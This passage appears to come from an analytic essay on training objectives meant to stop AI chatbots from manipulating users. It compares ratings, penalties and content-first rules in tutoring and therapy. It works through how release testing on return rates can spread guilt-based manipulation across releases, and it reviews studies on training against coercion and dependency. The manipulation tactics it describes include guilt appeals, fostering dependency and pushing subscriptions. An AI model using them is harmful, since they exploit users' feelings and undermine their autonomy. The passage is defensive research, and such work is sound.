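Suppose a pupil has a 20 percent chance of solving a quadratic equation, and a good lesson raises this to 80 percent. The shift penalty deducts 0.60λ from the lesson's score, compared with 0.35λ for the appeal to the father, so by this measure the lesson is worse than the manipulation. Under the path-specific objective, if the pupil's understanding counts as delicate, the lesson gets only the rating that a pupil who had learned nothing from it would give. The designer can avoid this by treating mathematical understanding as an ordinary target, which is reasonable because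 the answers are right or wrong and a later test on new problems can check them without asking whether the pupil enjoyed the lesson.

The content-first rule suits teaching best. A syllabus determines the content, and the tutor uses the user model to find out what the pupil has misunderstood. The rule would forbid the tutor from making the pupil feel guilty about unfinished homework, even if that worked, so some pupils would probably learn less.

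Therapy is harder because a lack of understanding is often not the problem. A woman who hasn't driven since a car crash may know the statistics and still be afraid. A therapist might first ask her to sit in a parked car and later to drive round the block. To choose each step, the therapist has to predict how frightened she will be, because a step that is too hard may put her off altogether and one that is too easy won't help. The content-first rule, taken literally, forbids this prediction.

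The rule needs an exception for influence that the person has requested. The system could predict the woman's fear to choose her next exercise, and its score could be how far she drives each week. The rule would still forbid using those predictions to get her to extend her subscription. She would know both the method and the goal, so the treatment would not depend on hiding anything from her.

A goal set in advance can reflect the user's illness. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage patterns he might otherwise have come to question. Someone therefore has to be able to revise the goal. If the chatbot can do this alone, it can choose goals that are easy to meet. A regular review with Charlie and a human therapist would be safer, but would lose much of the low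 cost and constant availability that make such chatbots attractive.

### How testing and release can restore the incentive

A company can train every version of its chatbot on a good objective and still end up with a manipulative product if it releases the version that brings the most users back. That choice works like the outer process in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that repeated retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation in this way. Jones and Bergen add that companies could quickly make a chatbot more persuasive with the tests they already use to find the best advertising slogan.

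The formula for choosing among messages, ρ × σ × Eₙ, also works for choosing among chatbots. Suppose a company trains 20 versions that appeal to guilt in 5 percent of their replies on average. The versions differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the use of guilt has a correlation of 0.5 with how many users return. For 20 versions, Eₙ is about 1.87. Choosing the version with the best return rate therefore raises the use of guilt by about

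0.5 × 2 × 1.87 ≈ 1.9 percentage points

This is too small for most testers to notice. But if the company builds each release on the previous winner and the versions keep varying by the same amount, guilt appears in about 24 percent of replies after ten releases, even though nobody rewarded it in training.

The calculation assumes that each round starts from the version that won the last one. If the company goes back to the original model each time, or if the training objective strongly penalises the use of guilt, the increase won't build up like this. The company could also apply the same standard at release as in training, and reject any version that uses more guilt than the one before. The company is unlikely to ignore return rates altogether, because a fall can also mean that the chatbot has become worse at its job.

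### Training against pressure and dependency

There is some early evidence that developers can train against these harms directly. The researchers behind *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* scored replies with this formula:

score = 1.00 × autonomy support − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

A small language model was trained on 2,000 artificial conversations, written from templates, to prefer replies with higher scores. Its average score was 0.34, compared with 0.16 for a version that had only learned to imitate good replies. A system that generated several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score reached 0.41.

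About 85 percent of the trained model's improvement came from its coercion score, which fell from 2.05 to 1.93. Its autonomy support score stayed at 3.79. On this evidence, the training made the chatbot less pushy but did little to help people think for themselves. It may be easier to teach a model to avoid pressuring people than to teach it to support their judgement.

These results provide little evidence about real users, because the researchers' own automatic evaluators assigned the grades. One person preferred the candidate-selecting system to the imitating version in 14 of 24 examples. Random choices would favour it at least that often about 27 percent of the time. The researchers tried only the imitating version on real conversations, and they used only ten.

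A better experiment would measure how the training affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a possible method, which measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much the model changes participants' beliefs and behaviour. The paper applies this method to public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

A developer could turn either measure into a penalty. Penalising the change in people would also penalise honest bad news, as in the case of the insolvent employer. Penalising the cues instead avoids this, but the model may learn to manipulate in ways that the list of cues doesn't cover. The study also examines which cues correlate with changes in people, which could help a developer decide which ones to penalise most. To check the result, researchers could reuse the comparison of true and false claims. If the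 training worked, the chatbot would become less convincing only when it argued for false claims.

| Proposal | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from a reader with no stake | The user's own feelings, which no longer affect the score | Knowledge of what this user needs, and protection from anything that also fools the reader |
| A penalty for changing the person | The choices or preferences that the person would have had otherwise | Truths that would change a decision, and much of teaching and therapy |
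| No credit for ratings gained through a changed mind | The person's state of mind as something the system has no reason to target | Protection from side effects, and from the use of feelings that are already there |
| Endorsement by the earlier self | What the person wanted before the influence | Room for the person to change their mind |
| Endorsement by the later self | The person's present view of their life | Protection from influence that produces its own approval |
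| Endorsement by every possible self | Each version of the person from a result it would reject | Most of what makes the system useful |
| Content first, then wording | The choice of facts and reasons | Tact, and therapy that works through feelings, unless the person has asked for it |
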